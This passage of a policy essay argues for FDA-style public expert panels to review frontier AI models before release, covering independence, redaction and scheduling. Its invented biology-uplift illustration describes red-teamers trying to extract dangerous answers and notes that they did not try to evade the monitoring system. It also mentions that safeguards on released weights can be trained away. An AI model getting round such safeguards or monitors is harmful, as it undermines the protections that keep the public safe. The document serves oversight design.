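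The rules on independence are strict, at least on paper. Under the regulation that set up the panel (EUR-Lex), the experts should be independent of every AI provider and adequately paid for work the AI Office requests. The Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) forbids them to take instructions from anyone and requires their declarations of interests to be public, whereas the FDA keeps its advisory committee members' disclosure forms confidential.

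The panel's work is much less open than its membership. It advises the AI Office and national authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Act does not require it to hold public meetings, publish the evidence it reads or take votes. Outsiders can check the experts' interests, but the Act gives them no right to hear the experts question a company, and there may be no vote to compare with the AI Office's decision.

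### Who could convene a panel in the United States

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. This regulator is the obvious body to convene a public expert panel, although the paper mentions no such panel in any of the three proposals.

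| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What a panel could advise on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Whether a model meets the government's safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Whether to approve a release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Whether a model is dangerous enough to block |

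The SAFE AI Act would give a panel the closest equivalent to the FDA's staff review, because government employees would do the testing and could write the critique. The MONITOR Act has the closest equivalent to the FDA's approval decision. A panel would have the hardest job under the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards, so members would have to decide both how much risk there is and how much is acceptable.

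None of this would happen soon. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* on 19 November 2026, and a draft of the bill followed within about two weeks. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028.

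Who convenes the panel also affects what the public could see. FACA, the open-meetings law behind the FDA's briefing packages, would normally cover a panel that advises the Commerce Department as a group. It would probably not cover one that a private verification organisation convened on its own. FACA also exempts the CIA's committees, and the director of national intelligence can exempt that office's committees on security grounds. A bill that called only for "expert review" could therefore produce a panel that meets in secret. To prevent this, Congress would have to name the convener and require open meetings.

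The Commerce Department could probably set up a committee without a new law, because FACA lets an agency head create one. But it could not make a developer hand over evidence or delay a release. It might get some evidence from the auditors whom developers are now hiring. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A panel could use the auditors' reports as the critical half of a briefing package, if the developers allowed it.

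### An illustration: a test of dangerous biology

The following example is an illustration, and the model, the trial and all the results are invented.

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, and the regulator wants to know whether it would help people without scientific training do dangerous biology. An outside evaluator recruits 200 volunteers without that training and randomly assigns 100 to use the model and the internet, and 100 to use only the internet. All of them attempt the same harmless laboratory task, which specialists chose because it is about as difficult as part of the work of making a dangerous agent. The model's safeguards are removed for the test because the evaluator wants to learn what it could do for someone who bypassed them. Graders who do not know which volunteers had the model decide who succeeded.

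Eighteen people succeed in the group with the model and nine in the other group. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 18.4. Because the interval includes zero, the developer reports that the model gave no statistically significant help.

That statement is accurate but not very reassuring. A drug company has to show that its drug has an effect, so it has reason to run a large trial. An AI developer would prefer to find no effect, and a small trial makes that result more likely even if the model does help. The regulator should therefore decide in advance how large an increase it would tolerate and ask whether the trial has ruled out a larger one. If the limit is 15 points, this trial has not done so.

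Suppose that each group had 400 people and the success rates were unchanged. The interval would run from 4.3 to 13.7 points. The trial would show that the model helps novices, but probably by less than the limit. The developer could no longer report that it had found nothing, and the evaluator would have no grounds to object that the trial was too small.

The evaluator tests the safeguards separately, on the version the developer wants to release. Twenty skilled testers try to get dangerous answers from it, and two succeed. With so few testers, the true success rate could be from about 1% to 32%. The developer replies that its monitoring system detected both successful attempts within a day.

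The evaluator disagrees with the developer's conclusion that the model is safe to release, because some volunteers hardly used the model, whereas a determined person would have months to practise with it. The two successful testers also did not try to hide from the monitoring system. The developer answers that most real novices would give up sooner than paid volunteers. These arguments are about trial design, much like those over sotorasib, and a panel could hear both sides without learning anything about how to make a weapon.

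### What the panel would discuss in public

The main reason to close part of the meeting is the risk that true information, once published, would help someone cause harm. Specialists call this an information hazard. In the illustration, the regulator could divide the material like this:

| Subject | Open part | Closed part |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Groups, grading, analysis plan and the limit set in advance | The exact task and materials |
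| Volunteers | How many there were and what training they had | Anything that identifies them |
| Result | Success rates, the difference and its uncertainty | Conversations with the model, and the steps it helped with |
| Safeguards | Number of testers, number who succeeded, time to detection | The methods that worked |
| Evaluator's dissent | Each objection and how far it could change the conclusion | Hazardous examples behind the objection |

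A statistician reading the open part could notice if the developer had treated a small trial as proof of safety. A reader could also see whether the developer had changed its analysis after learning the results, the fault FDA staff found in Capricor's trial.

Readers of the open part could not judge how closely the harmless task resembles the dangerous one, and if the resemblance is poor, the other results mean very little. Panel members would have to examine the resemblance in the closed session. They should then say publicly how well they think the task represents the danger, and how many of them disagree. Outsiders would have to trust that judgement, but it would come from a panel whose interests they could check, rather than from the developer alone.

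### Who would rule on redactions

The regulator should decide what is withheld from the public, and the official who decides should not also review the model. The developer and the evaluator would each propose redactions. A biosecurity specialist with no ties to the developer would advise on the hazards. Someone should also be assigned to argue for publication, because in the FDA's process only the agency's own staff can do that.

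Each redaction should show how much text is missing and whether the reason is danger or commercial secrecy. Anthropic's reason for its redactions to METR's report, that the information could help other developers go faster, mixes the two. If the regulator considered them separately, it could apply a strict test to each, asking what an attacker would gain from a passage and whether a summary would do the developer much commercial harm. The evaluator should also be free, as METR was, to say whether its conclusions depend on the missing text.

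A developer that lost a dispute could go to court, as a drug sponsor can. Its model would stay unreleased during the case, so the developer would have little reason to sue over a minor passage.

A law on AI panels would also need to fill a gap in the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 would protect many of the developer's secrets, but not necessarily a dangerous method that government testers had worked out themselves. The government could classify the method, but then only panel members with security clearance could see it. Congress could instead write a narrow exemption for details that would help someone cause mass harm, and state that summary results are not exempt under it.

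### A real finding without its method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not reveal their methods. Their researchers had made the discoveries separately in the preceding months, while testing unreleased models.

The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US cryptography standards that should withstand quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

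The announcement is useful even without the method. Organisations that read it know to switch to the newer standards sooner, and both companies said they would move their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Attackers learn that a weakness exists, but not where it is.

Anthropic had disclosed much more about an earlier discovery. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details with much less risk. A panel could likewise withhold a method because of the harm it could do now, not merely because its subject is dangerous.

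The December announcement did not go smoothly. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The government had referred to the discoveries on 2 December, three days before the companies explained them. People who hear that some cryptography is weak, but not which, will guess. A single account that independent experts had checked might have caused less alarm. Because of the government's announcement, readers did not have to rely entirely on the companies, but they still could not see any of the evidence or learn whether any expert who had seen it disagreed.

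### The questions and the duty to answer

In the biology illustration, the regulator should put two questions to a vote. The first would be whether the trial gives reliable evidence that the model raises novices' chances of success by no more than 15 points. The second would be whether the safeguards are strong enough for a public release. On each question, all members would vote at the same time and then explain their votes, as FDA committees do.

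With 100 people in each group, the arithmetic almost settles the first question. With 400, a member would have to decide whether the evaluator's objections undermine a result whose numbers look acceptable. A member could also vote no on the first question and yes on the second if they thought the model may be dangerous but few people could get round its safeguards. If the regulator asked only whether the developer should release the model, it would not learn which of these judgements led a member to vote yes.

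The regulator should ask for public comment and then choose the 15-point limit before the trial. How much extra danger the public should accept is a political question, and biologists have no special authority over it. Panel members could still say that the limit was too high or too low, but the developer should not be able to argue for a new limit once it knows the result.

The panel's advice should not bind the regulator, which may have evidence or duties that the panel lacks. But if the regulator departs from a vote, it should publish its reasons before the developer releases the model. It should answer the members' main arguments and identify any evidence they had not seen. If it wants to rely on an argument that the panel never discussed, it should take that argument to the panel first, which the FDA did not do before approving aducanumab.

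### When a summary is dangerous too

Even the open part could do harm. If a panel reported that a model had doubled novices' success in a biological task, it would tell people which model to misuse or steal. The cryptography announcement carries a similar risk, because researchers are more willing to spend months looking for a weakness once they know it exists.

For most evaluations, this is a reason to publish results carefully rather than withhold them. Developers already publish summary results of dangerous tests in their system cards, so a panel would mainly add criticism to information that is already public. If the panel meets before release, most people who read the result cannot yet use the model, and the developer can strengthen the safeguards before they get access.

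A few findings will be too dangerous to summarise straight away. The regulator should then be able to delay the open part until defenders have had time to act. It should announce at once that it has delayed something, give the general reason and set a date for reconsidering the delay. The announcement may cause some alarm, as in December, but without it neither Congress nor the public could tell whether the regulator was protecting people or sparing a company embarrassment.

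### Finding members without ties to developers

Few people understand frontier models well without having worked for a developer, taken its money or depended on it for access. This problem is smaller than it first appears, because the biology panel would need several kinds of experts, many of whom will never have worked with an AI company. Microbiologists can judge whether the harmless task resembles the dangerous one, statisticians can judge the trial, and security specialists can judge the safeguards.

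The panel would also need someone who knows how to get the best performance out of a model, since a weak attempt would make the model look safer than it is. That person is more likely than other members to have ties to a developer. The regulator could let them speak but not vote, as the FDA can do with conflicted specialists, and grant a waiver only when nobody else could fill the role.

The Commission appointed 60 experts, which suggests that enough people are available, although it doesn't show how strictly the Commission applied its independence rule. The US regulator should also require public declarations of interests, and it should count ties to a developer's competitors as well as to the developer. A member with shares in a rival company could gain from a delay, and a former employee may still hold shares in the developer.

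### Models that change after the review

An AI developer can update a model every few weeks, whereas a drug company cannot quietly alter its drug after approval. The developer can also give the same model new abilities by connecting it to other software, or weaken a safeguard because too many customers complain about refusals. The public may therefore learn little about the June version of a model from a panel's vote on the March version. Carpenter and Ezell were right that it is difficult to define the product.

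The panel could address this by advising on a named version with stated safeguards and recommending which changes should lead to a new review. In the illustration, the evaluator could keep a short version of the biology test and repeat it after each update. The model would be reviewed again if its score rose clearly, a safeguard was removed, or it was released to a much wider group, but not after a minor update that left the score unchanged. Salvador's plan is similar in that the regulator would attach instructions for continued safety to each approval.

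The method would fail if a developer published its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Anyone could then copy the model and train the safeguards away, and the developer could not take it back. In that case, the panel should judge the model as if every user had a version without safeguards.

### Keeping the convener from avoiding hard cases

The FDA has shown how easily an agency can stop consulting its advisers. An AI regulator might face stronger pressure to do so, because a public argument about one model could affect a large company's share price and the government's plans for AI.

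The Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, CAISSI, has already faced questions about its independence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This does not prove that anyone has interfered with a test. But if such a centre could decide whether to call a panel, it might avoid a meeting that the White House did not want.

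Congress could limit this discretion by requiring a meeting in some cases, such as when a trial fails to rule out an increase above the limit or when an evaluator disagrees with the developer about whether a model is safe to release. A third of the panel's members should also be able to demand a meeting, much as the European experts can raise an alert. The regulator should have to explain any exception before the release, not afterwards as the FDA does.

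Compulsory meetings would not help much if the regulator could choose members who shared its view. The results of the FDA's peptide votes depended on eight new appointments. Fixed, staggered terms would make it harder to replace a majority just before a controversial meeting. Congress could also let a body outside the department, such as a scientific academy, nominate some of the members.

The number of meetings under these rules could be manageable. If four developers each satisfied one of the conditions twice a year, the panel would meet eight times a year, as often as FDA committees met in 2021 about first approvals of drugs.

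### Fitting a review between releases

The most serious practical objection is that a panel modeled on the FDA's committees could be too slow for AI. The FDA notifies the sponsor 55 business days (about 11 weeks) before a meeting, and an AI developer could release more than one model in that time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions in general as slow.

But Amodei himself recommended in November that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The FDA's full 11-week calendar (77 days) would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes Amodei's wait as applying to a company's own AI research, not to public release. A panel could still use the time, and for a test of whether a model can automate research, the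 most important decision is whether to use the model internally.

Anthropic has so far adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though Amodei said the company might lengthen it. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, during which it moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company can evidently bear a delay of that length when it chooses to, and use it well.

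A review would also not halt research. Gould and Bostock tested the waiting period in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with their best existing AI system, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock present this as a criticism because they think the proposal would gain much less time than Amodei hopes. It also means that a company would lose less from a two-month review than it might fear. These figures depend on a forecast of how AI research will speed up, which nobody can yet check.

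The regulator could make the process considerably faster than the FDA's. It could keep a standing panel whose members have already passed conflict and security checks. It could ask the developer and the evaluator for a joint document with separate sections, like the ones that the FDA's cancer centre uses. It could also agree on most of the redactions when it approves the trial's design, before anyone knows which passages will be embarrassing. The schedule might then look like this:

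| Business days | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 before the meeting | Developer and evaluator submit their sections, with hazardous details in a closed appendix |
| 25 before | Regulator rules on any disputed redactions |
| 17 before | Regulator's staff add their own assessment |
| 10 before | Members receive the full package, and the public receives the open part |
| Day of the meeting | Open session, closed session and public votes |
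| 5 after | Regulator announces its decision and explains any departure from the votes |

The process would take 35 business days, or seven weeks, which fits within a 60-day wait. The public would have ten business days to read the package, instead of the FDA's minimum of two.

The schedule starts when the results are ready, and a trial with 800 volunteers could easily take longer than the review. The evaluator would have to run the trial on a late version of the model while the developer was still training it, then repeat a shorter test on the finished model. If the two results differed much, the meeting would have to wait. Anthropic's present 14 days (ten business days) would leave time only for the public to read the package, so the developer, the evaluator and the regulator would have to finish all their work before the model was complete.
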